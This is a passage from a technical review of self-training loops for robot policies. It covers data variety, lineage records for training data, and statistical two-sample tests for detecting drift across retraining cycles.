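Grislain and colleagues also checked whether the range of starting states from which the robot completed tasks was narrowing. They described each of these states by the robot's joint positions, the objects' positions and orientations, and the settings of the lights, drawer and slider. They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces many measurements with a few combined axes that capture as much of the variation as possible, and calculated the area of the convex hull, the smallest outline without dents that encloses all the points. This area grew from 79.7 for the demonstrations to 85.6, 90.7 and 94.5 over three cycles.

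The steady growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because each dataset includes all the earlier ones. Adding points can't shrink a convex hull as long as the axes stay the same, so the area wouldn't shrink even if the newest policy succeeded from only a handful of positions. To detect narrowing, the researchers would need to measure each cycle's new rollouts separately.

The hull's area also depends only on the outermost points. A thousand starting states bunched in the middle, plus one at each corner, give the same area as a thousand spread evenly across the same region. The measure covers only starting states, so it leaves out situations that arise later in an episode. It also leaves out how varied the robot's actions are, so it would not change if the robot began grasping every block from the same side.

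Another of their experiments did find some specialisation. They trained one controller on the demonstrations and another on an equal number of first-cycle rollouts. Given goal images from human demonstrations, the first succeeded 90.0% of the time and the second 87.6%. With ORCHID's own planners, the controller trained on rollouts did better, because it had adapted to the plans it usually received.

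### Deliberate variety

Replayed starting states lead the robot into new situations, but the policy may still handle each situation in only one way. *SIME* addressed this by adding noise while the policy collects data. Its policy is a diffusion model, which begins with random commands and refines them over a series of steps. The researchers added noise to the policy's internal summary of what the cameras see, using strong noise in the early steps and none in the last ones. The early noise can change the robot's whole approach to an object, and the noise-free final steps keep the movement precise.

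The noise lowered the collecting policy's average success rate by 8 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of starting states where all ten attempts failed, from 32% to 21%. On balance, this benefits a loop that discards failures. The researchers then kept successes only from starting states where fewer than half of the attempts had worked.

They compared several versions on a simulated task in which the robot picks up a can, starting from 20 demonstrations.

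| How they collected and selected rollouts | Success after one cycle |
|---|---|
| No rollouts | 65.8% |
| No added noise, difficult starts only | 68.8% |
| Random noise on the commands, difficult starts only | 59.1% |
| More randomness in the policy's usual sampling, difficult starts only | 66.7% |
| Noise in the internal summary, all successes | 70.8% |
| Noise in the internal summary, a random sample of successes | 67.2% |
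| Noise in the internal summary, difficult starts only | 72.9% |

*SIME* therefore has separate evidence for both of its main choices. Adding noise to the commands made the next policy worse than one trained without rollouts, presumably because it learned to imitate some of the shaking. Selection also mattered, since the random sample was the same size as the set from difficult starts but brought only about a fifth of the gain.

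The researchers repeated the cycle five times on the can task, with and without the internal noise, using the same selection rule in both loops. The policy kept improving with the noise, but without it the gains shrank after the first cycle and sometimes disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that added variety can keep a loop from stalling. It comes from a single simulated task, though each success rate is based on 2,000 trials across four training runs.

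In a one-cycle test, a real arm had to put one cup inside another. Success rose from 34% to 48% with ordinary rollouts and to 74% with the noise. Each figure comes from five attempts at each of ten starting positions. Without the noise, repeated attempts from the same start tend to end the same way, so 50 trials may give little more information than ten.

### A separate policy to collect the data

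Developers can collect data with a different policy from the one they want to improve. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, trained small policies with reinforcement learning and used their rollouts to pretrain a large VLA. The small policies take little compute to train and can become better than the demonstrations they started from, but reinforcement learning tends to settle on one way of doing each task, which makes the dataset narrow.

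An obvious remedy is to reward variety directly. Developers can give the policy a pattern number z and a bonus when a classifier q can recognise the pattern from the state the robot reaches:

bonus = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With four equally common patterns, the bonus is log 4 ≈ 1.39 if the classifier is certain and correct, and zero if it assigns all four equal probability. Yang and colleagues argue that this can discourage exploration. The classifier hasn't been trained on new states, so the bonus falls when the robot tries something new that might solve the task. The policy can also collect the bonus through distinct but useless behaviors, such as reaching for four different wrong places.

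Their method, DLR, draws its variety from the human demonstrations instead. A neural network first sorts the states in the demonstrations into patterns. A small policy then learns to imitate whichever pattern it is given. Finally, reinforcement learning improves each pattern using only a reward for success, with no bonus for making the patterns differ. They begin as different behaviours, and each can improve without having to turn into the others.

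Yang and colleagues pretrained VLAs on equal amounts of data from DLR and from ordinary reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned them on new sets of simulated tasks. The VLAs pretrained on the more varied DLR data did better, and they improved as the amount of that data grew, whereas more data from the single-pattern policies did not bring the same benefit. The equal dataset sizes make this a fair test of variety, but data passed only once from small policies to a large one, so the experiment did not test repeated cycles. The patterns come from the human demonstrations, so DLR preserves and improves existing variety more than it creates new variety.

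Residual reinforcement learning is another way to build a stronger collector. Developers keep the large policy fixed and train a small one to add corrections to its commands. They can then train the large policy on the improved rollouts. *SIME* cites earlier work that did this in simulation and transferred the result to a policy that works from camera images. The corrections may not help, however, as similar ones brought no gain in the chess study.

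### Where each cycle starts training

The systems also differ in what they carry over from one cycle to the next.

| System | Most cycles | Each new policy starts from | Task data used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 2 | The pretrained VLA | Everything collected so far |
| Zhang and Shah's system | 1 | The original VLA | New rollouts only |
| ORCHID, full version | 10 | Random weights | Everything collected so far |
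| ORCHID, fine-tuned version | 3 | The previous policy | New rollouts only |

Amin and colleagues restart both the policy and the value function from their pretrained checkpoints in every cycle. They report that this was "useful for avoiding drift over multiple iterations". They add that continuing from the latest model might also work, but give no results for it.

By "drift" they seem to mean gradual change in the model itself. Restarting undoes whatever successive rounds of fine-tuning have done to its weights, such as eroding skills from pretraining. But the earlier rollouts stay in the training data, so if the first policy had a clumsy way of holding a shirt, the restarted policy can learn the habit from that policy's 300 rollouts. Restarting also doesn't guarantee steady progress. Cui and colleagues also restarted in every cycle, and their success rate peaked after the second.

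The two versions of ORCHID come closest to testing the effect of restarting. The full version averaged 3.64, 4.05 and 4.28 tasks in a row after its first three cycles. The fine-tuned version was almost as good at first but levelled off, averaging 3.52, 3.76 and 3.80. However, the versions also differ in how much data they keep and how long they train. In the third cycle, the full version made 12 to 25 times as many training updates. Grislain and colleagues suggest that more training might have helped the fine-tuned version, so the cause of its plateau is unclear.

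Starting from a pretrained checkpoint doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep its old skills after the next round of fine-tuning. Amin and colleagues trained a specialist for each task and tested it only on that task, so we can't tell from their results whether the espresso policy could still fold a shirt. Grislain and colleagues tested all 34 tasks after every cycle of the full version of ORCHID and found that success rose in every category. But ORCHID collected new rollouts of all 34 tasks in every cycle, so no skill went unpractised long enough to be forgotten.

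## Lineage records and where they break

Some of the results above are hard to interpret because readers can't tell what a policy trained on. Amin and colleagues don't make clear whether one laundry policy trained on human corrections, and Mirchandani and colleagues give two success rates for what looks like the same data mixture. A *lineage record* would help in both cases. It links each policy to its training data, and each rollout to the policy that produced it and the rule that selected it.

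### What a record has to hold

To reconstruct a cycle, developers need at least seven things:

- Who controlled the robot in each frame. The human share depends on this, and control can change hands several times in one episode.
- The checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) that produced each rollout, with its run-time settings. With *SIME*'s added noise, for instance, the same checkpoint behaves quite differently.
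- The selection rule and its version. RECAP's threshold for a positive label differed between tasks, so the name of the method doesn't settle what the policy learned from.
- The rejected episodes, or at least a description of each.
- The sampling weights, because the files in a dataset don't show how often training used each of them.
- The state of the hardware, including calibration, repairs and worn parts. A loose camera mount changes which action suits an image.
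- The parent policy, whose weights the new policy started from. In the fine-tuned version of ORCHID, each cycle trains only on new rollouts, so the demonstrations reach later policies through those weights alone.

### Human share and generation depth

Developers can use a lineage record to calculate how much of a policy's training data came from humans. In an invented example, policy 0 trains on 1,000 human demonstrations and produces 1,000 accepted rollouts. Policy 1 trains on all 2,000 episodes and produces another 1,000 rollouts. Policy 2 trains on all 3,000 episodes. If the episodes have the same length and weight, human demonstrations make up one third of policy 2's training data.

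*Generation depth* is the number of policy-to-data steps that separate an episode from human demonstrations. Demonstrations have depth 0. A rollout's depth is one more than the average depth of the data behind the policy that produced it:

```
Batch                    Data behind the policy             Mean depth
Demonstrations           none                               0
Rollouts of policy 0     demonstrations (average 0)         1
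Rollouts of policy 1     both batches above (average 0.5)   1.5
```

The 3,000 episodes have an average depth of 0.83, so policy 2's rollouts will have a depth of 1.83.

Loops with the same human share can differ in depth. If the developers keep every batch, the tenth batch of rollouts has a depth of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, and the human share is 9%. If they instead mix 9% demonstrations with only the newest rollouts, the tenth batch has a depth of about 6.8. In the grasp-angle example, the loop that kept every batch also preserved more variety.

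Suppose that 200 of the rollouts lose their labels and the software counts them as human. The recorded human share of policy 2's mixture rises from 33% to 40%, and the recorded average depth falls from 0.83 to 0.73. If the 200 came from policy 0, the error also affects policy 1's rollouts, whose recorded depth falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

The error does more damage if the developers use the labels to set the weights. Suppose they draw half of all training samples from the "human" episodes, but that pool holds 1,000 demonstrations and 200 mislabeled rollouts. The true human share is then 42%. If another 200 rollouts slip into the pool each cycle, they make up half of it by the fifth cycle, and the true share falls to 25% while the recorded share stays at 50%. The developers lose the stability that a fixed human share offers in theory, even though they haven't changed any settings.

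### What a standard robot dataset stores

Many developers keep their recordings in the format of LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robot-learning toolkit. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, a dataset holds video files, tables of states and actions, and metadata. The metadata include the names and shapes of the recorded signals, the frame rate, normalisation statistics, task descriptions, and each episode's length and location.

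The third-party notes *LeRobot Dataset v3* list five fixed columns for every frame: a global index, the episode number, the frame's position in the episode, a timestamp and a task number. TensorAuto's *Source code for opentau.datasets.utils*, from a library that reads the format, lists the same five. None of these columns records who controlled the robot or which policy was running. Developers can add columns for this information, but the format doesn't include them by default.

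One of LeRobot's recording tools does add some of it. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes five ways to run a trained policy on a robot, four of which can save recordings:

| Mode | What it saves | Documented label for human control |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Everything the policy does, continuously | None |
| Highlight | Stretches that a person chooses by pressing a key | None |
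| Episodic | One episode at a time, in the same way as the tool for recording demonstrations | None |
| DAgger | Human corrections, and the policy's own actions if the user asks for them | `intervention=True` on each human-controlled frame |

The DAgger mode's tag supplies the first item on the list above, but it doesn't identify the policy that was in control the rest of the time. The other modes leave more for the developer to remember. The page describes no field that distinguishes an episodic rollout from a demonstration, so the dataset's name may be the only clue.

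In sentry mode, the software also starts a new episode whenever the video file reaches a convenient size, without the robot resetting. One episode can therefore contain the end of one attempt and the start of the next, so a single success label would make little sense. The record would need separate markers for where each attempt began and ended.

### How RoboLineage builds the chain

*RoboLineage* (2026), from researchers at TranscEngram, the University of Hong Kong and the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes a system that keeps a much fuller record and runs alongside a laboratory's existing training software. AI agents built on language and vision models write most of the entries, and fixed rules check them. The researchers use "rollout" for any recorded episode, including teleoperated ones, so "episode" is clearer here.

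Each entry is a *typed artifact*, a small file whose required fields depend on its type. It also carries a creation time, the identifiers of the entries it builds on, and *content hashes* of them. A content hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the string. One cycle produces the following chain:

1. A robot profile lists the cameras, joint readings and action signals, with calibration hints and warnings. A task contract defines the stages of the task, what counts as success and which episodes may enter the training data.
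2. The system records the raw video and signals, with their hashes. The entry for the episode states how the laboratory collected it and, if a policy was involved, which one.
3. A vision-language model reviews selected frames during the recording and again afterwards. The resulting annotation gives the outcome, the stage at which any failure occurred and the frames that support the judgement.
4. An *admission decision* states whether the episode may be used for training, whether a person should look at it, and why the system excluded it if it did. Useful failures go into a separate pool. If an operator overrules the system, the entry stores who did so and on what evidence.
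5. Before training starts, a *dataset lock* fixes the list of admitted episodes and the hashes of everything behind them.
6. The policy's own entry links its checkpoint to the lock, the training code and the parent policy. Later entries add test results and a recommendation to deploy the policy, hold it back, return to an older one or collect more data.

The laboratory corrects a lineage record by adding a new entry that identifies the one it replaces, and leaves the old entry unchanged. An auditor can then see both what the laboratory believed when it trained a policy and what it learned later.

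The next table compares LeRobot's documented standard fields with the minimum fields that *RoboLineage* specifies.

| Needed to reconstruct a cycle | LeRobotDataset v3 | RoboLineage |
|---|---|---|
| Who controlled each frame | No standard field | Collection method and operator events for each episode |
| Policy behind each rollout | No standard field | Yes |
| Selection rule and version | No standard field | Yes, in the task contract |
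| Rejected episodes | No standard field | Kept, with reasons |
| Sampling weights | No standard field | Not listed, but a hash identifies the training configuration |
| Hardware state | Signal names and shapes | Robot profile with calibration hints and warnings |
| Parent policy | No standard field | Yes |

Two gaps remain in the last column. Operator events might be enough to work out who controlled each frame, but the minimum fields don't include a label for each frame, and the researchers leave the recording of corrections during deployment to future work. A training configuration can't be recovered from its hash, so if the sampling weights are in the configuration file, someone has to keep that file as well.

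The structured entries average 68 KiB per episode, about 0.09% of the 72.6 MiB average for raw recordings. Active human work before training fell from 130 minutes per 30 episodes with the laboratory's usual scripts and spreadsheets to 54 minutes with the system, mostly because operators no longer had to watch every video in full.

### How often the reviews were wrong

A chain of this kind can be no more reliable than its admission decisions. To test those decisions, the researchers collected 500 episodes of 25 tasks, and two experts labelled each episode without seeing the system's decision. The experts initially agreed on 98% of the admission decisions and settled the rest by discussion, rejecting 194 episodes in total.

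| Method | Rejected episodes that it admitted | Correct outcome | Correct stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model watches the video directly | 16.0% | 78.4% | 58.0% |
| Full system without the final observation | 6.2% | 89.0% | 78.0% |
| Full system | 2.1% | 96.0% | 88.0% |

All three rows use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the difference comes from the evidence it received. The 2.1% represents only four episodes, so the true rate could be roughly 1% to 5%. In one of the four, a stack of cubes looked stable in the last camera view but slid apart after the gripper let go. The final observation is meant to catch such cases, and leaving it out tripled the error rate. The system also wrongly excluded 14 of the 306 acceptable episodes from the training data.

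The system also sent 74 episodes to a person, who changed 18 of the decisions. On a subset of 200 episodes, a weaker model running on the laboratory's own computers sent 26.5% of all episodes for human review, compared with 13.5% for Claude. It also admitted 6 of 100 rejected episodes, while Claude admitted 2.

Random errors of this size matter little, but the design is vulnerable to consistent ones because it uses the same procedure to review training episodes and trials of the finished policy. If the reviewer always mistook a Z-fold for a proper fold, it would admit bad folds to the training data and then count the next policy's bad folds as successes. The lineage record would not reveal the error, because it would still be complete and every hash would match.

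### Recollection rounds without a measure of drift

The researchers then used the record to decide what data to collect next on real robots. They ran three rounds for cube stacking and drawer opening. Each round added 30 accepted demonstrations and used 30 trials of the current policy to look for failures. They repeated the whole procedure three times and tested every final policy in 60 new trials.

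| How they chose the new demonstrations | Stacking | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any new data | 25.0% | 26.7% |
| Same range of situations as before | 36.7% | 37.8% |
| Count of recent failures by stage | 66.7% | 62.2% |
| RoboLineage without records of earlier rounds | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| RoboLineage with records of earlier rounds | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Human expert | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The two versions of RoboLineage provide the useful comparison for judging lineage, because both had the same evidence about the current round but only one could also look up earlier rounds, including previous policies' results and collection plans. That version did 12 to 13 points better. Each figure is based on 180 trials, so chance in the trials alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though each method had only three training runs.

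However, this was probably not a self-training loop, because the paper calls the added episodes demonstrations, and the policy's trials served to diagnose failures. If people controlled the robot in all the new training episodes, the human share stayed at 100%.

The researchers also didn't measure drift. They report success rates for every round but don't compare any round's data with the original dataset. The mix of data must have changed, because the plans specified new situations. In the stacking task, the focus moved from grasps in unfamiliar parts of the table to centring the cube before release, and then to the release itself. The system counts how often each stage and each kind of failure appears in a dataset, so the researchers had some of the information needed to compare each round with the original.

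### A shared vocabulary for the links

RoboLineage uses its own file types. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a more general way to describe such links. Its three basic categories are *entities* such as files, *activities* that use and produce entities, and *agents* responsible for the activities. In a retraining loop, a rollout would be an entity that a collection activity produced using a policy checkpoint, and the robot would be an agent.

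*Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (Ortega, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) applies PROV to tests of a wheeled robot in simulated buildings. The team ran 400 configurations ten times each and stored the results as a network of about 307,000 statements. Users can run a short query to list the input files for any scenario or calculate its failure rate.

Of the 4,000 runs, 290 failed. Eighty of those failures came from eight configurations that started the robot too close to a wall, so the fault lay in the test set-up. An analyst can separate these from real navigation errors because every result is linked to its configuration. Developers of a retraining loop need the same links, or they may retrain the policy to correct failures that the scene caused.

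Ortega and colleagues did not retrain anything, and they know of no earlier study that modelled provenance for robot data. No standard vocabulary exists for many facts about robots, so they had to invent their own terms. Two laboratories that both follow PROV may still produce records that a computer can't join. They also warn that some settings exist only as unstated defaults, and that others may become known only when a physical robot starts up. The hardware state can't be reconstructed later unless someone records it at startup.

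### Where the chain breaks

#### Merging and converting

Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* recommends merging the original demonstrations with the new recordings and fine-tuning on the result. The control label, an intervention tag, can be lost in this merge. According to Hugging Face's *Using Dataset Tools*, the software only merges datasets with identical features. The tag appears to be one of these features, and ordinary demonstrations don't have it, so the developer must either add it to the demonstrations or remove it from the new data. The guide gives a one-line command for removing a feature, but adding one requires writing some code, so deleting the tag is the easiest way to make the merge work, at least in that version of the tools.

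When adding the `intervention` column to the demonstrations, a developer might set it to `False` because no policy was running for people to interrupt. But people controlled every frame, so this value makes the demonstrations look like the policy's own behaviour.

Converting recordings between formats can lose labels in a similar way. Rerun's guide *Export recordings to LeRobot datasets* shows an example configuration that names the columns for actions, states, task descriptions and videos, but has no entry for who controlled the robot. Unless the developer carries that column over another way, it remains only in the original files.

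Dataset names are also a weak substitute for links. The Human-In-the-Loop guide tells developers to fine-tune on the merged data, but the command below that instruction includes only the dataset of new recordings. Someone who found the command a year later couldn't tell whether the mixture had contained any demonstrations. They could tell from a dataset lock, because it lists the episodes themselves.

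#### Brief human control

When one label covers a whole episode, a short takeover can distort the recorded share of human control. Suppose a person took over in 300 of the 2,000 rollouts in the worked example, for a tenth of the frames each time. People then chose the actions in 34.3% of all frames. If the developers label the 300 episodes as policy-controlled, the recorded human share is 33.3%, which is close. If they label them as human, the share is 43.3%, and the policy's mistakes that led to the takeovers are counted as human behaviour.

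The second error is tempting because a person did rescue those episodes. It does the most harm when developers trust human actions more than the policy's. RECAP, for example, gives a positive label to every human correction. Applying that rule to whole episodes would teach the next policy to repeat the errors that made someone step in.

#### Missing weights

Mirchandani and colleagues' nut task used 50 human demonstrations and 100 rollouts. An outsider who had every file but not the sampling weights would conclude that demonstrations made up one third of the training mix, when their actual share was about one half.

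Even when the weights are equal, episode counts can overstate the human share of the data, because policies often work more slowly than people. If each rollout in the worked example lasts 1.5 times as long as a demonstration, human demonstrations make up 33% of the episodes but 25% of the frames.

#### Deleted rejects

Discarded episodes are the easiest part of the record to lose. In LeRobot's episodic mode, an operator can press one key to discard an episode and record it again. In highlight mode, the software saves only what someone selects. The command for deleting episodes from a finished dataset changes the original unless the user gives the result a new name.

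Without the rejected rollouts, developers can't separate the effect of the filter from a change in the world. In the conveyor example, someone who saw only the accepted rollouts might conclude that fewer boxes arrived near the edge than in the middle. Developers also can't use a better success detector to recover the good folds that an earlier one wrongly rejected.

At RoboLineage's average sizes, keeping 1,000 rejected episodes takes about 71 GiB. If that is too much, a team could keep only the structured entries, which take about 66 MiB. These would preserve the starting conditions and the reason for each rejection, but nobody could review the videos again.

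#### False labels with valid hashes

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the system recorded the hash, but the contents may have been false from the start. If an operator leaves the collection form set to "teleoperation" while a policy drives the arm, the false label and every lock built on it will still have valid hashes.

Once someone discovers the labeling error, developers can follow the lineage links forward to every policy that trained on the episode. To discover it, they need evidence other than the label itself, such as a log of which program was sending commands or a watermark in the policy's actions.

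#### The same record for different outcomes

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't show how the mixture affected the policy. After ten cycles of full replacement, the grasp-angle loop and a loop in which each policy copies its data exactly have the same number of batches, a human share of zero and a depth of ten, but only the grasp-angle loop has lost most of its variety. The developers can only tell the two apart by comparing the recorded states and actions themselves, which requires statistical tests and an untouched copy of the original demonstrations.

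## Comparing datasets across cycles

The usual tool for comparing recorded states and actions is a *two-sample test*, which measures how different two sets of episodes look. The *null hypothesis* is that both sets come from the same distribution. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 5% will get a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where the distribution hasn't changed. The test's *power* is the probability of an alarm when the distribution has changed.

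Comparing a cycle's whole training mixture with the original demonstrations wastes power, because the mixture contains those same demonstrations. With a fixed human share h, the equation for the mixture rearranges to

pₖ − p₀ = (1 − h) · (qₖ₋₁ − p₀)

The auditor can therefore compare just the newest rollouts with the demonstrations, then multiply the difference by 1 − h to get the difference for the mixture. In the half-human version of the grasp-angle example, the variance settles at 0.68 for the rollouts and 0.84 for the mixture. If the angles roughly follow bell curves, detecting the change in the rollouts with 80% power takes about 210 episodes per set, and detecting the change in the mixture takes about 1,000.

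### Three ways to measure a difference

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Counts of actions in bins, for each set | A number from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | A list of features for each episode, and a formula for similarity | A distance, which is zero if the distributions match |
| Classifier test | Episodes labelled by the set they come from | Accuracy on unseen episodes, about 50% if the sets look alike |

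#### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The auditor divides the range of each action into bins and counts how often the actions in each set fall into each bin. Dividing by the totals gives two lists of shares, P and Q. With M as their average,

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

In the earlier example of low-temperature sampling, operators approached a mug from the left 70% of the time and the first policy did so 77% of the time, a divergence of only 0.005. After five rounds of replacement, more than 99% of approaches came from the left, and the divergence from the operators' data was about 0.15.

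*Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare rollouts with teleoperated demonstrations. The policy looks up earlier images and actions during long household tasks. One version used its whole memory at each decision, and another used only the most relevant entries. In simulation, the rollouts and demonstrations started from identical states, so differences in starting position could not affect the result. The divergence was 0.07 with the whole memory and 0.06 with the selected entries.

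The text gives no margin of error for this small gap. Shah and colleagues treat the measure as a diagnostic, because copying an expert exactly may not be the best way to do a task. They also use "drift" to mean one policy's departure from the expert, so their comparison doesn't show how data change across cycles.

Binning becomes difficult when an action has many parts. Seven joint commands with ten bins each make ten million combinations, while 500 episodes of 300 frames contain only 150,000 frames. Most bins stay empty, so even two random halves of one dataset can look different. A *permutation test* accounts for this. The auditor pools the episodes, reassigns them to the two sets at random and recalculates the divergence, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the original.

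#### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works without bins. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two sets' averages that any function in a chosen class of smooth functions can produce. In practice, the auditor calculates it from the similarity of pairs of episodes:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

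Here x and x′ are different episodes from the first set, y and y′ are different episodes from the second, and k measures similarity. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where the *bandwidth* σ sets the scale. Two episodes one bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three bandwidths. MMD² is positive if episodes resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. The estimate can be slightly negative when the distributions match.

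The choice of k determines which changes the auditor can find. Gretton and colleagues point out that a quadratic k can't separate two distributions with the same mean and variance, however different their shapes, while the exponential one can, given enough data. They also describe a *witness function*, which is high where the first set is denser and low where the second is, so the auditor can see which episodes produced the difference.

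*VANE* (2026) applied MMD to robot images, using 1,000 frames from two public training datasets and 1,000 from each of two simulated test suites. One fixed policy turned each frame into 2,560 numbers. The bandwidth was set from the training frames and kept the same for both suites. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared a VLA's internal representations of different scenes, set the bandwidth separately for each comparison by pooling the two samples. This approach suits a single test, but a fixed bandwidth is safer over several cycles because otherwise the scale of the measurement changes along with the data.

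#### A classifier that tries to tell the sets apart

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the third method in five steps:

1. Label every episode in one set 0 and every episode in the other set 1, with equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
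4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the sets come from the same distribution, the number of correct answers follows the same distribution as heads in n fair coin tosses, where n is the number of test episodes. With 200 test episodes, an accuracy above about 56% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

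Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% triggers an alarm 41% of the time with 200 test episodes, and needs about 620 for 80% power.

Accuracy is easier to interpret than MMD. According to *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), which compares driving scenarios, twice the best possible classifier's advantage over chance equals the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Because a weaker classifier can only underestimate this distance, a true accuracy of 60% means that some kind of episode is at least 20 percentage points more common in one set than in the other.

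*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that when a classifier is trained to tell two datasets apart, small differences in every dimension can add up to surprisingly high accuracy. For example, if each of 2,560 independent, normally distributed features shifted by 0.05 standard deviations, an ideal classifier would be right 90% of the time. A change in lighting alone could also produce high accuracy.

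*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) shows that the accuracy test is almost a special case of MMD in which the trained classifier provides the similarity measure.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods for detecting distribution shift on two sets of small images with many kinds of artificial change. Given 100 new images, a classifier trained to separate old from new detected 21% of the changes, and MMD with its best set of features detected 43%. A simpler method detected 47%. It separately tested each output of a network trained to recognise the images' contents, then corrected for the number of tests. With 1,000 images, the three rates were 51%, 61% and 70%. The ranking may not hold for robots, but separate tests of grasp angle, path length and duration are a reasonable place to start, and their results are easy to understand.

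### Measuring coverage and spread directly

A two-sample test can give the same positive result whether the robot has started handling new situations or stopped handling old ones. Auditors therefore also need measures that show the direction of the change.

One such measure, from *BEACON* (2026), compares training data from different domains. Adapted to compare rollouts with demonstrations, it divides the average distance from a rollout to its k nearest demonstrations by the typical distance from a demonstration to its own k nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that the rollout is about as close to the demonstrations as they are to each other, and a value of 3 means that it is three times as far away. Calculating from rollouts to demonstrations finds new situations, and reversing the direction finds situations the loop has lost, which ORCHID's growing hull area could not reveal. Every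 cycle's sample should be the same size, since neighbours get closer as a dataset grows.

For categories such as strategies or starting regions, the auditor can calculate an *effective number*, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each category's share. Two equally common packing strategies give 2. In the earlier example, ten cycles of filtering with full replacement left strategy B with 1.7% of attempts. The effective number is then 1.09, although a simple count of strategies would still be 2.

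Total variance can hide a narrowing of action spread, so the auditor can group episodes by starting state, calculate the variance of the grasp angle within each group and average the results. Repeated attempts from the same start, like those in *SIME*, give a cleaner measurement.

Training length can also affect the result. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) notes that a policy's rollouts typically vary widely early in training and become narrower as it fits the demonstrations. If developers train the third policy twice as long as the second, its rollouts may be narrower for that reason alone.

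### Choosing what to compare with

An auditor can compare each batch of rollouts with the previous batch or with a *frozen baseline*, a fixed set of original demonstrations. The choice matters when drift is slow, because small differences between consecutive batches can add up to a large difference from the baseline.

In an invented example, one feature, such as the average grasp angle, shifts by 0.05 standard deviations every cycle. Each cycle's dataset has 500 independent episodes, and an auditor tests the difference in means at the 5% level.

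| Cycle | Chance of detecting the change since the previous cycle | Total shift from the baseline | Chance of detecting the total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.05 | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.10 | 35% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.20 | 89% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.50 | Nearly 100% |

Detecting a shift of δ standard deviations with 80% power requires about 15.7/δ² episodes in each dataset. At a shift of 0.05 per cycle, comparing neighbouring cycles takes about 6,300 episodes per dataset. After ten cycles, when the total shift is 0.5, about 63 are enough. A team that compared only neighbouring cycles could easily miss the drift in all ten comparisons.

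In the illustration, drift builds up gradually from the demonstrations. In practice, the first policy's rollouts may already differ sharply from them, since policies often move more slowly than people or in straighter lines. Using the first policy's rollouts as a second fixed reference helps separate this initial gap from later drift.

The size of the baseline also limits how small a shift an auditor can detect. With m demonstrations, even an unlimited number of rollouts gives 80% power only for shifts of at least 2.8/√m standard deviations. For the 50 demonstrations in Mirchandani and colleagues' nut task, that is about 0.4 standard deviations.

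No published robot study appears to have run a two-sample test against a frozen baseline over several retraining cycles. Grislain and colleagues measured starting states, and Cui and colleagues limited how far actions could move from the original policy's. Both came close, but neither tested whether two sets of episodes came from the same distribution.

### False alarms over many cycles

If nothing changes and an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests against a shared baseline aren't independent, so the chance is somewhat lower. But if the baseline is unusual, the same false alarm may recur in every cycle.

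The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, each needs a p-value below 0.5%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. It also reduces power, so detecting the half-standard-deviation shift takes about 107 episodes per set instead of 63.

A loop with no planned end needs a different rule. The auditor can use a threshold of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) in cycle k, which gives 2.5% in the first cycle, 0.8% in the second and 0.05% in the tenth. The thresholds never add up to more than 5%, however long the loop runs, but changes become harder to detect in later cycles.

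*Sequential tests* let an auditor check the results continually. Some use *e-values*, which are never negative and have an average of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) combines them with the classifier test. In a simplified version, the auditor makes a series of bets, starting with a stake of one unit. A coin toss decides whether each episode comes from the baseline or the rollouts, and a trained classifier guesses which. A correct guess multiplies the stake by 1.2, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.8.

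If the sets match, the classifier's guesses are right half the time on average, and the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 150 guesses. Each guess must use a new episode, so a small frozen baseline soon runs out.

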